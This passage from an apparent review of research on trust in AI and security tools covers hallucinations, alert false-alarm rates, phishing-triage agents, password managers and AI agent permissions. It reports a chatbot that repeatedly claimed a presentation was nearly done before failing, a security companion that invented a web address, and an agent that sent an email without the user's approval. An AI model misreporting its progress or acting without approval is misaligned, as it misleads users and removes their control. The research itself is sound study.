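The result for ability depends on the job being difficult. Suppose an able accountant gets an easy job right 99% of the time and a poor accountant gets it right 70% of the time. A client who is 80% sure that her accountant is able will be only 12% sure after a single failure. Successes may not have counted for more than failures in the experiments with pumps and picture tests because much of that work was routine, so success was weak evidence of ability.

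Judgements of integrity also spread across different parts of a relationship, while judgements of competence tend to stay within one, according to Connelly and colleagues. If the accountant turns out to be weak on foreign taxes, the bookkeeper may still give him the payroll, but if he has lied about his expenses, she will have doubts about the payroll too.

A meta-analysis of 150 samples, covering 37,366 relationships between organisations, compared the effects of different kinds of trust. Trust in a partner's integrity was about ten times as effective as trust in its competence at reducing the cost of running the relationship, including monitoring and settling disputes. Firms that trusted a partner's competence also tended to spend more on drawing up the contract, while firms that trusted its integrity tended to spend less. A firm may be keen to work with a skilled partner and still want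 a detailed contract.

The ten-to-one ratio is about costs between organisations, so it doesn't mean that integrity matters ten times as much for trust. It also doesn't show how much consistency matters, because Connelly and colleagues count reliability under competence and shared values under integrity.

With software, users often can't tell which kind of failure they have seen. A false citation from a language model could look like ignorance or a lie. Once users decide that a product has acted against them, they have good reason to distrust its other functions too. If the bookkeeper's software assistant had been designed to hide a fee, the same company would also have designed its invoice sorting, whereas an accountant who steals may be acting alone.

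### Apology and denial

Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin, Cecily Cooper and Kurt Dirks tested how to repair each kind of damage in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004). Participants judged a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return in an earlier job. The accusation was either that the applicant knew too little about the tax code or that the applicant broke the rules on purpose to please a client. The applicant either apologised or denied responsibility.

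An apology worked better when the accusation was about competence, and a denial worked better when it was about integrity. An apology admits guilt and promises to do better. Admitting one mistake does little damage to trust, since able people make mistakes, and the promise is believable because people can learn what they didn't know, such as the tax code. Admitting to fraud confirms that the person was dishonest, so few people will believe a promise not to do it again.

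The same research found that denial helped people whom later evidence cleared, but when later evidence showed guilt, people who had apologised recovered more trust than those who had denied wrongdoing.

The pattern only partly carries over to machines. In an experiment by Sarah Sebo, Priyanka Krishnamurthi and Brian Scassellati (2019), a robot broke a promise to a human opponent during a competitive game, then either apologised or denied it. People were more likely to retaliate when the robot had presented the breach as a matter of integrity and then denied it. The denial was probably hard to believe because the robot had broken its promise to them directly. Software companies often face the same problem, because logs and screenshots can show what a product did.

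A person's apology matters because the person may act differently next time. A chatbot can apologise fluently for a wrong tax answer and give the same answer the next day, because apologising doesn't retrain the model. Unless the product stores the correction, the apology changes only the tone of the conversation. The bookkeeper would learn more by asking the tax question again in a new chat than by reading the apology.

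A maker that has fixed a fault can tell users what went wrong, which answers it affected and what is different now. Colquitt and Rodell's finding about candid explanations gives some reason to expect this to help, though the finding concerns supervisors rather than machines. An explanation can also win back more trust than the repair justifies.

### Living with known errors

Users of language models expect errors, which changes how they react to them. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 participants who used language models, 82% had heard of hallucinations (false answers that sound plausible) and 68% had knowingly encountered them.

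Of the participants, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. The 49% should not be read as forgiveness, because some of these people may have trusted the models so little to start with that they already expected errors. One participant described having been "very skeptical from the beginning".

The 31% is also hard to interpret. Some participants hadn't known about hallucinations until the survey showed them an example, and they seem to have lost trust immediately. One said that every answer they had ever received from AI now made them feel insecure. Their reaction shows how much an unexpected flaw can damage trust, but not what happens when people discover errors gradually. All the answers come from a single survey, so they record how people remembered their trust changing.

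About one in nine users said they adjusted their trust to what was at stake. One said they would fully trust an answer if it was "ok to be wrong", but would trust it only about 70–80% if it had to be right. This is a sensible way to use a tool that is sometimes wrong, and a single trust rating would misrepresent users who do it.

Makers can also influence which results users count as errors. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 drivers for ride and delivery apps an AI tool that recommended working hours and estimated earnings. Over repeated trials, drivers trusted the tool more if they thought its estimates were accurate. Showing a range of possible earnings also raised trust, although the researchers had expected the visible uncertainty to lower it. A driver who earns $120 would count an estimate of $150 as an error, but not a range of $110 to $190.

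A range is an honest way to present an uncertain estimate, so trust gained this way may well be deserved. It is less reassuring that more cautious wording and more detailed estimates made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust in it was low.

### Continued use without trust

People who keep using an AI for months don't necessarily trust it. Beacock and colleagues, funded by Google, studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. They collected video diaries, interviewed people at home or at work for about two hours, and interviewed 12 of them again.

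Participants kept using chatbots after serious errors because they felt the chatbots made them more capable. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare an investor presentation. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She wrote the presentation herself and went on using the chatbot. A medical student who had received a made-up figure in investment advice said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

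Beacock and colleagues conclude that traditional models of trust can't explain this behaviour. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Lee and See had already separated trust from reliance, and people can have good reasons to use something they don't trust. Suppose a draft letter from the bookkeeper's assistant saves her 15 minutes when it is good and wastes 10 when it is bad, and one draft in five is bad. She gains 10 minutes per letter on average, even if she reads every word before sending it. She therefore has good reason to use the assistant while relying on herself to catch its mistakes.

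The sample also favours people who persist, because the researchers recruited people who already used a chatbot every day and were unlikely to include anyone who had given up after a bad error. Still, the interviews are good evidence that errors don't always drive people away. This is a concern because those who stay include the people an error could hurt most. Participants with unstable lives and little support from others reported the largest gains and used chatbots for more sensitive matters.

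Stopping isn't proof of distrust either. In the trial of the student coach, students had to use it for four days and could then choose whether to use it for the next three. Eleven kept using it daily, five used it now and then, six used it once or twice, and eight stopped. Shah and colleagues report that students who cut back mostly blamed their workload, and some had reached their goals. One who continued said that checking in before bed had become a habit.

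If the bookkeeper's firm keeps the assistant for three years, her usage record could look the same for any of these reasons.

| Why she still uses it | What would probably end it |
|---|---|
| She trusts it | A failure or breach that changes her opinion of it |
| Habit | A break in routine, such as a long holiday |
| Lack of an alternative | A better product, or a colleague with time to help |
| Her boss requires it | A new boss |
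| It saves time even though she checks everything | Errors that take longer to find than the work would have taken |

Long use can leave people unable to do the work without the machine. De Jong asks whether professionals who rely on AI keep developing their own judgement or slowly lose it, and notes that measures of trust and reliance may not reveal the loss. After three years of letting the assistant work out depreciation, the bookkeeper may no longer be confident of doing it herself. She would then depend on the assistant more and be less able to notice its mistakes, even if she trusted it no more than she did in the first month.

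Researchers can separate some of these motives by making use optional, offering a rival product or recording how often people check the results. But behaviour alone will sometimes mislead them, as when the logistics experts overrode a planner they trusted and the medical student kept using a chatbot he did not trust. Researchers therefore also need to ask users why they accepted or rejected a result.

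## Security tools: judging competence when success is invisible

The bookkeeper's firm also pays for a program that scans incoming email for fraud. In its first year, the program has warned her about 60 messages, all of them harmless, and nobody seems to have stolen any money. The program may have blocked several attacks before they reached her, or there may have been none to block. Or a criminal may have got past it and may now be reading the firm's email. Her experience would be much the same in all three cases.

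People usually learn how competent a system is by watching it succeed and fail, but with security tools they rarely see either. Attacks are rare, and a prevented attack leaves little trace. People may discover a missed attack only months later, when they notice missing money or stolen files.

Attackers also change their methods, so a tool's good record may not last. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems and investigate alerts. One engineer expected language models to miss the most sophisticated attackers, who use their own tools "that no one has seen before". But a chief security officer thought the attacks of the past five to ten years were "still largely the same". A tool's record is therefore probably a better guide to how it will handle common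 attacks than targeted ones.

### Why a good detector can look incompetent

Suppose a detector examines 1,000,000 events, such as emails or logins, and 100 of them are attacks. It catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless events.

| | Attacks | Harmless events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| No alert | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |

Only about one alert in 102 is real. Someone who investigates 100 alerts has a 37% chance of finding no attack. A detector that never raised an alert would be useless, but it would classify 99.99% of events correctly, compared with 99% for the good detector.

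The researcher Stefan Axelsson raised this problem in 2000. It affects intrusion detection systems, which monitor computers and networks for signs of attack. According to *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), more than 90% of the alerts from a typical system are false, and often as many as 99%. For half of the alerts in the example to be real, the detector would have to flag no more than about one in 10,000 harmless events.

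Users' opinion of the detector depends on which events they count. In Guo and Yang's running score, with successes and failures weighted equally, trust would settle near 0.01 for someone who counted only the alerts and near 0.99 for someone who also counted every harmless event that passed without an alert. An analyst who spends all day on false alarms may therefore think the detector is terrible, while a manager who never sees them thinks it works well.

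The alerts may still be worth investigating. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a standard formula for how likely an attack must be before an investigation pays off:

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, an alert is worth investigating when its chance of being real is above 1/11, or about 9%. In the example, where that chance is about 1%, investigating makes sense if a miss costs more than 101 times as much as a false alarm. If each check takes ten minutes, a missed attack would have to cost more than about 17 hours of work, which a serious breach easily could. But checking all 10,098 alerts would take nearly 1,700 hours, and a small firm may not have the staff.

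### False alarms, misses and silence

Designers usually set safety alarms to go off at the slightest sign of danger, so that the alarms miss as little as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that most of these alarms are false, and that operators may begin to respond slowly or not at all. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect.

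Studies of alarms distinguish compliance, which means acting on an alert, from reliance, which means acting on silence, for example by taking fewer precautions because no alarm has sounded. Most research on automation uses "reliance" more broadly. It would make sense for false alarms to reduce only compliance and for misses to reduce only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to control a drifting target while watching a gauge for failures. Some had no help with the gauge, and the rest had one of three automatic alarms. There were 80 trials, half with a real failure. One alarm made no mistakes, one gave 32 false alarms and one missed 32 failures. The students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

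Students whose system never gave false alarms responded to real ones in about 0.4 seconds, even if it missed most failures. Students whose system was prone to false alarms took 1.7 seconds, longer than the 0.9 seconds that students with no alarm needed to spot the same failures. The students with the false-alarm-prone system also controlled the target less well while the alarm was silent, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance.

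One possible reason is that people notice a false alarm immediately but may notice a miss late or never. Frequent, obvious mistakes could make the whole system seem unreliable. But in this experiment, the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether the student had been right, so students learned of misses within 30 seconds. Security staff get no such signal after a missed attack, so the difference between the two errors may be larger for them.

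*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* found the same lopsided pattern in people's behaviour, but not in their stated confidence. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016) instead found that, among 88 people in a flight simulation, false alarms affected only compliance and misses affected only reliance. The studies found that false alarms make people less willing to act on alerts, but their results differ on whether false alarms also make people less willing to rely on silence.

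These changes in behaviour don't always reflect changes in trust. Chancey and Handley found that trust helped explain why false alarms reduced compliance, but their evidence favoured trust having no role in how misses affected reliance. In *The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics*, an experiment with 44 people, trust partly explained why participants agreed more with reliable alarms, but it did not explain the effects of having more false alarms or more misses. Someone who knows that an alarm misses things may watch the gauge more closely without distrusting the alarm.

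Researchers also disagree about whether false alarms or misses reduce trust more. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* cites research in which false alarms typically reduced trust less than misses did. The paper concerns pill dispensing, where a false alarm is a minor interruption but a miss could result in a patient getting the wrong drug. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* cites some studies of driver warnings in which frequent false alarms reduced compliance and others in which they made little difference.

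The size of the harm and the number of errors probably explain much of this. A discovered miss that leads to a serious loss is likely to damage trust more than one false alarm does. But the detector in the example produces 9,999 false alarms for every miss. Even if that miss damaged trust 1,000 times as much as one false alarm, the false alarms together would do about ten times as much damage as the miss.

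### Phishing detectors and the emails they clear

Phishing uses fake messages or websites to trick people into giving away passwords or money. Tools that detect it are common, but *Human Trust in Automation in a Phishing Context* notes that researchers have studied trust in automation less in security than in fields such as transport.

In an experiment summarised in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), Chen, Zahedi, Abbasi and Dobolyi gave 865 people a tool that detected phishing websites, much like the warnings in a web browser. People's trust was better calibrated when the detector was more accurate and less well calibrated when the consequences were more serious. The detector's speed made no significant difference. People with better-calibrated trust relied on the detector more and were more willing to use it in future, and those who relied on it more were better at avoiding phishing sites.

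Accuracy was also the most influential feature in a study of email warnings covered by the same review. When warnings were more accurate, people caught more phishing emails, were more likely to follow the warnings and felt less anxious. Competence therefore matters in security when researchers can control it and know which sites and emails are fake, but the bookkeeper doesn't have that information about her inbox.

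False alerts may seem useful at first because they can make people more careful. In a role-playing study reported in *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018), between 32% and 44% of people clicked the link in a phishing email with no warning. Warnings reduced clicks, and so did false alerts. But the study suggested that constant false alerts could eventually lead people to ignore similar warnings.

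The best evidence on how professionals treat a "not malicious" verdict comes from a randomised trial at Microsoft, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Bono asked 167 security analysts to classify 25 emails each. One group saw the verdicts and reasons of Microsoft's AI agent, while a control group worked without it. The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 real emails in the collection, so Bono planted two for each analyst: an attack that the agent had supposedly cleared and a harmless email that it had supposedly flagged.

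| Agent's verdict | Analysts who agreed after seeing it | Control group giving the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% |

The agent's "not malicious" verdicts significantly affected analysts' decisions, but its "malicious" verdicts did not. Analysts who saw the agent clear the planted attack were almost three times as likely to miss it. They had read beforehand that about 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct, and the agent cleared 20 of their 25 emails, so they had reason to expect about one of those 20 verdicts to be wrong.

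Some of the difference may come from the order of the emails. Analysts with the agent saw all the flagged emails first, so the planted attack was hidden in a long run of harmless ones. The control group saw the emails in random order.

Bono concludes that the agent should close the emails it clears without human review, because people mostly agree with it and so gain little by checking them. This saves a lot of time, but analysts who reviewed cleared emails still caught 54% of the attacks planted among them. If the agent catches 80% of attacks, Bono's figures imply that a team would stop about 70% of attacks by checking only the flagged emails and 81% by checking all of them. If nobody reviewed cleared emails, the team would also lose its most direct way of finding out what the agent misses.

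### From false alarms to missed attacks

Researchers doing fieldwork in security operations centres have long described false alarms as a source of exhaustion and burnout. Thurner and colleagues note one exception, a study by Kokulu and others in which staff did not see false alarms as a main problem. They complained more about organisational issues, such as managers' attention to metrics.

Analysts who face more false alarms work more slowly, but they may judge alerts just as well. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* studied how 51 people recruited at a university judged 50 alerts each. The alerts were about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. Half of the alerts were false for one group and 86% were false for the other.

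The second group took about 40% longer and was not significantly less likely to spot a real attack. But typically only 33% of the alerts they passed on for investigation were real, compared with 80% in the first group.

This mostly reflects the mix of alerts rather than worse judgement. On average, people in the first group passed on 78% of the real attacks and, judging from the published averages, about 20% of the false alarms. At those rates, 39% of the alerts they passed on from the second group's set would have been real, close to the second group's actual average of 42%. Both groups classified about three quarters of the alerts correctly. A manager who judges analysts by how many false alarms they pass on makes the same mistake as a user who judges a detector that way.

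The people Thurner and colleagues interviewed between January 2025 and April 2026 had all used language models, and they feared instead that analysts would rely on the models too much and let real attacks through. One summed up the change as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Only a minority would trust a model to make decisions alone. Most wanted models to lean towards false alarms, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but may never learn of a missed attack.

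One manager described how trust could spread from one task to another. People use a language model in daily life and it works, so they start using it for security. It seems to work there too, so they skip one review, then another, until the model is making more of the decisions without anyone noticing. This could plausibly lead to misplaced trust, because success at writing summaries is weak evidence that a model can recognise an attack.

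Some interviewees were less cautious. One analyst thought acting late was riskier than acting wrongly, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly blocked account the next day. A chief security officer had already automated part of the response to suspicious logins. Some of the interviewees' comments were predictions rather than accounts of experience. The researchers had also presented over-reliance as one of five risks to discuss, which may have made it more prominent in the interviews.

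### An AI companion that showed its evidence

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts used an AI system in a university's security operations centre. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts for about 14 months and built a "companion", a language-model program that gathers evidence about an alert and drafts a report. For the last four months, other experienced analysts could choose to use it too.

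At first, the companion described the results of its searches in words. The descriptions were correct, but analysts would not accept them, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand. The researchers then attached screenshots of the pages the companion had consulted. Analysts used the companion on three cases in the four weeks before this change and on 105 in the nine weeks after it. The increase can't be attributed to the screenshots alone, because there were so few early cases and the companion also changed in other ways.

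A screenshot is good evidence that a search took place and of what it found, because the language model could write text but not make images. It doesn't show that the companion looked in the right places or interpreted the results correctly. In one case, the companion confused malware mentioned in an alert's background notes with malware on the computer it was investigating. In another, it invented a suspicious web address, and an analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

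Analysts often used the companion's evidence but changed its conclusion. They reused at least some of its text in 91% of cases, but agreed with its verdict in 67% and kept its recommendation in 69%. Analysts sometimes had knowledge that the companion lacked. For example, it gave uncertain verdicts on 15 alerts for a type of connection that is common on a campus where students run their own devices, and analysts closed all 15 as harmless.

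Analysts also used less of a draft when they disagreed with its verdict. The typical overlap between the draft and the final report was 97% when the two verdicts matched and 68% in the seven cases where they conflicted outright. Overlap was also higher when analysts had written their own instructions for the companion (98%) than when they used the original ones (70%). However, keen users may have been more likely to write their own instructions.

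The analysts' agreement with the companion doesn't show that it was right. In all 38 cases where it classified an alert as harmless and analysts could have added an action, they added none. Most of these alerts were probably harmless, but nobody independently checked them, so the study can't show whether the companion and the analysts made the same mistake. Three analysts handled 100 of the 108 cases. They said the companion saved them time, which is a reason to use it whether or not they trusted it.

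### Confidence scores and explanations

Many security tools show a confidence level for an alert. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared this with other kinds of explanation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 alerts with help from an AI.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Trust rating (0 to 100) |
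|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 65% | 54 |
| Written reasons | 71% | 63 |
| What would have changed the verdict | 78% | 71 |
| Confidence score, with written reasons on request | 82% | 78 |

People trusted the AI least when they saw only a confidence score. The ratings came from a scale of how much people trust automation, so they don't show whether that trust was deserved, although Rajhans describes them as "trust calibration". Encouragingly, higher ratings went with better decisions, but the less experienced participants sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically. Rajhans, who works for a security company, calls the resulting advice preliminary because so few people took part. Small samples are common in the field because security analysts are busy and hard to recruit. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) had only six respondents for their survey in *A Framework for Using and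 Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*.

Confidence scores could also lead analysts to miss attacks. Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated analysts who saw badly calibrated scores and investigated an alert only if its score was at least 0.7. These analysts missed more attacks than a rule with a threshold of 0.5. But raising the threshold can only reduce the number of alerts investigated, so the result follows largely from the assumed threshold of 0.7. Whether real analysts would behave this way is still to be tested.

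### Which perceptions still matter?

Most of the evidence from working security teams is qualitative or comes from very small groups, and much of it records what people say about trust, which may differ from how they behave. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an experiment on automated advice, stated trust correlated at only 0.45 with compliance, accounting for about a fifth of the variation in compliance.

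Perceived competence still seems to matter a lot, but people have to judge it indirectly. The university analysts judged it from visible evidence and their own view of the case. One of Rajhans's participants similarly liked explanations that let them test whether the AI's logic "matched my mental model". Such checks work less well when the analyst would also have missed the attack.

Reputation can also take the place of experience. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* cites studies in which people who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time acted on it about that often.

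Suppose two users have read different accuracy figures for the same security tool, so that in Guo and Yang's model one starts with trust of 0.95 (a = 19, b = 1) and the other with 0.60 (a = 12, b = 8). If they learn of only two attacks in a year, and the tool blocks both, the first user's trust stays at about 0.95 and the second's rises only to 0.64. A firm can give them more evidence by sending itself harmless simulated attacks and counting how many the tool catches, though this tests only the kinds of attack that someone thought to simulate.

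Users may be tempted to judge a security tool by its consistency instead of its competence, because they can check consistency without knowing which emails are attacks. The bookkeeper could send herself the same suspicious message twice and see whether the program treats it the same way. Some practitioners want this kind of consistency. One told Thurner and colleagues, "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms." But the interviews don't show how much consistency adds to trust once people have judged the tool's competence.

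A consistent tool can also miss the same attack every time, and a steady record can make people less watchful, as it did in Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulator. Attackers can exploit a predictable weakness. If a tool makes mistakes on foreign invoices, a bookkeeper who knows this can check them, but a criminal who discovers it first can send every fake invoice in a foreign currency.

There is less evidence on value alignment, but people care about which mistakes a tool is designed to avoid. Among Chancey and Handley's participants who faced high risk, beliefs about the system's purpose helped explain how false alarms affected compliance. People may put up with more false alarms if they think the designers were being cautious for their benefit. But the bookkeeper, who has to deal with every harmless warning, may want less caution than the firm's owner, who would bear the losses from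 a missed attack.

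## Security tools: the maker's motives and the access it is given

A program that scans a bookkeeper's email for fraud has to read all of it, including the payroll, the bank's messages and her boss's letters to a divorce lawyer. If the program's maker wanted to sell that information, a more capable program would do more harm.

Many security tools need access to private data or accounts. A password manager stores the passwords for a person's other accounts. A virtual private network (VPN) sends internet traffic through the provider's servers, so the provider can see which sites its customers visit. An encrypted messenger handles private conversations, and an AI agent with login rights may be able to send email, change files or move money. Users therefore have to judge who controls the tool and what those people want, as well as whether it works.

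Value alignment is narrower here than in the theory of shared values, in which people leave decisions to those who think as they do. A VPN customer needs a provider that won't spy on them, not one that shares their outlook on life. But a mismatch has worse consequences here, because the provider has access to the customer's internet traffic, and a dishonest provider can do more harm with that access if it is competent.

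### A company or a machine?

Integrity predicts trust in companies better than it predicts trust in technologies. In *Consumer Trust*, Khamitov, Rajavi and colleagues pooled 2,147 results from 549 studies published between 1970 and 2020, with 324,834 respondents in 71 countries. Of these results, 983 concerned what predicts consumers' trust, and the rest what trust leads to. The researchers grouped the predictors into those based on integrity and those based on reliability.

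| Predictor | Group | Corrected correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Integrity | 0.46 |
| Ethics and social responsibility | Integrity | 0.43 |
| Attachment to the brand or firm | Integrity | 0.41 |
| Perceived quality | Reliability | 0.41 |
| Perceived value | Reliability | 0.35 |
| Marketing investments | Reliability | 0.26 |
| Competence | Reliability | 0.21 |
| Perceived risk | Reliability | −0.12 (not significant) |

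The integrity group averaged 0.43 and the reliability group 0.35, a statistically significant difference. Competence has a much lower correlation here than in research on colleagues (0.67) or AI (0.70), but the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval roughly 0.04 to 0.38). Perceived quality, which is close to what other researchers would call a product's competence, was about as strong a predictor as ethics.

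Integrity's lead also depends on how the researchers grouped the predictors. A firm can have a good reputation because its products work, and people can be attached to a brand without thinking it especially honest. Most of the evidence is correlational.

The results differed according to what people were being asked to trust.

| Object of trust | Integrity group | Reliability group | p-value of the difference |
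|---|---|---|---|
| Brands and firms | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.002 |
| Specific products and services | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| Industries | 0.59 | 0.29 | below 0.001 |
| Technologies | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.054 |

For technologies, reliability came out slightly ahead, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. This fits Yu's finding that ability predicts trust in AI better than character does.

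Khamitov and colleagues did not analyse security tools separately. A password manager is a technology, a product and the work of a firm, so the same person could judge it first like a company and later like a machine. When deciding whether to hand over their passwords, they have reason to think about the firm. Once they are using the program, they may think only about whether it fills in the right password.

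Security is what economists call a credence quality, one that buyers can't easily check even after using the product. Khamitov and colleagues found no sign that buyers rely more on the seller's integrity in such cases. The integrity group averaged 0.43 for credence qualities and 0.45 for others. Financial risk made a larger difference. Perceived risk had a correlation of −0.59 with trust where a lot of money was at stake and −0.10 where little was. The weak overall figure for risk may therefore understate its importance for a tool that guards a bank account.

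### What people value and what they install

In *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes (2025) asked 200 people what would make them more willing to use a password manager. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification says, which the survey described as being "mathematically correct".

| Feature | Said it would make them more willing |
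|---|---|
| Easy for beginners | 87.0% |
| Mathematically correct | 86.5% |
| Made by a trustworthy and familiar company | 81.5% |
| Free | 78.0% |
| Certified by the "Password Manager Security Group" | 76.5% |
| Tutorials and other support | 73.5% |
| Inexpensive | 69.0% |

Most of the differences between these features were not statistically significant. The researchers had invented the certifying group to see whether people would approve of anything that sounded good, and about three quarters approved of it. Respondents could welcome every feature, so the percentages are weak evidence of which one they would choose if they had to give up another.

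Users' reasons for adopting a password manager are more informative. *The (Un)suitability of Passwords and Password Managers in Virtual Reality* (2025) reports a survey of 126 people, 81% of whom used a password manager. Of those users, 88% gave convenience as a reason and only 27% gave security. Among the people who didn't use one, only about 24 in total, 62.5% gave reasons to do with trust, such as fear of a breach or of losing access.

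*Online Authentication Habits of Indian Users* (2025), a survey of 90 people, found a similar pattern. Seeing password managers as convenient was strongly associated with using them. Of those not currently using one, 47% cited a lack of trust and 38% said they could remember all their passwords.

Trust may therefore work as a minimum requirement. People who doubt the maker would stay away, and those without serious doubts would choose whatever is easiest. The trust game with puzzles showed a similar pattern once its rules guaranteed a minimum of decent behaviour. But the surveys can't confirm this, because people who haven't got round to using a tool may cite distrust as a more respectable reason.

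Many people hand over their passwords without thinking of it as a decision to trust anyone. In the survey by Carreira and colleagues, 52% said they did not use a password manager, but two thirds of those people saved passwords when their browser or device offered to. Most people who did use a manager had the one that came with their device or browser, so they had largely accepted a default. Only five of the 90 Indian respondents had used a dedicated manager from another company.

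VPN customers care about security but often choose a provider for other reasons. *All of them claim to be the best* (2022) reports a survey of 1,252 VPN users in the United States, of whom 82% used a VPN for protection from threats. When they ranked what they looked for in a provider, 73% put speed in their top three, 55% price and 44% an easy-to-understand app. About 34% put a clear explanation of what data the provider records in their top three, though 17% ranked it first.

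These users were not typical, since many came through Consumer Reports, an organisation that tests products, and 59% were over 65. Their rankings don't prove they would give up privacy for speed. Customers can measure speed and compare prices, but they can't see what a provider records, so they may assume all providers are about equally safe. Respondents who knew more about security gave more weight to the provider's data practices.

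More than half of the respondents had used recommendation websites to find a VPN, and 94% of those who had considered such sites at least moderately trustworthy. According to the study, VPN advertising was largely unregulated. A customer who can't judge a provider's motives may therefore rely on a website with motives that are just as unclear.

Answers also depend on how researchers ask. In *Understanding How and Why University Students Use Virtual Private Networks* (2020), 19 of 32 interviewees said a provider's good reputation was the most important factor, while survey respondents ranked cost, security and ease of use highest. Only three interviewees said they were more likely to use a VPN if their friends did.

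Friends should matter far more in the choice of an encrypted messenger, because both people need the same app. The bookkeeper can't use a messenger with her clients if none of them has it, however honest its maker is. She may also install a rival app because all her clients use it, even if she dislikes the company behind it. The number of people who use a messenger is therefore a poor measure of how many trust its maker.

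### Would users leave after a breach?

Carreira and colleagues also asked people whether each of eight possible failures would make them stop using a password manager. 96% said they would stop if someone else gained access to their stored passwords. Fewer said they would stop if the stored passwords were deleted (70.5%) or if the program generated a password without the numbers they had asked for (54.5%). People seem to mind someone else gaining access to their passwords more than losing access themselves.

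How people would actually behave is less certain. In the virtual-reality survey, people who avoided password managers often mentioned recent breaches, which suggests breaches discourage some potential customers, but the survey doesn't show how many existing customers left. Five people in the Indian survey had stopped using a password manager, and their complaints included that it was hard to use. Neither survey followed one company's customers before and after a breach.

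Fewer than 96% are likely to leave, because moving several hundred passwords to another program takes time and doesn't recover the stolen copies. Customers have to change the exposed passwords whether they leave or stay. Some would put off both jobs, and a company would be wrong to take their staying as a sign of trust.

Customers' reaction would probably also depend on whether they saw the breach as a failure of competence or of honesty. Attackers can rob even a careful company, but customers would have reason to doubt the honesty of one that kept quiet about the theft for months.

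### What people let AI agents do

AI agents take actions themselves, such as running commands or editing files, and many ask the user's permission before certain actions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about these requests and then surveyed 115 more. The 107 who answered the questions on permissions compared different kinds of request.

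| Request or circumstance | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent wants to read but not change anything | 98% more likely to agree |
| The agent works in an isolated environment | 82% more likely |
| The access has clear limits | 81% more likely |
| They trust the tool or vendor from experience or reputation | 57% more likely |
| Safeguards constrain risky actions | 55% more likely |
| The agent wants to delete files | 69% less likely, and 23% would never agree |
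| The agent wants sensitive data | 62% would never agree |
| The agent wants email or other personal information | 59% would never agree |
| The agent wants full administrator rights | 56% would never agree |

More people chose limits on the agent's access than chose trust in the tool or its vendor. Security analysts are similarly reluctant to let AI make decisions alone. But the survey answers came from a checklist, and the researchers didn't test which perception best predicted what people delegated. The trust option also combined experience, which is mostly evidence of competence, with reputation, which could concern competence or character, so the survey can't separate trust in competence from trust in character.

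Many practitioners don't check requests closely. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time, and 32% watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably. Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of its requests.

People who often approve a tool's requests don't necessarily trust it. Most requests may be harmless, and people get tired of reading them. One interviewee said that with three hours left before a deadline they would read nothing. Another said they trusted the tool, "but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to". In the survey, 63% had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed.

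An agent that does good work can still lose trust by acting without a final check. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students five tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an agent that can use files, email and the web. The students rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each task.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
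| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the final version of an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Trust was lowest for the email, which the agent sent without showing it to the student first. All 20 students mentioned this, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which people accept the quality of the work but regret that the agent acted without their approval. They link respect for such limits to integrity, which they distinguish from ability.

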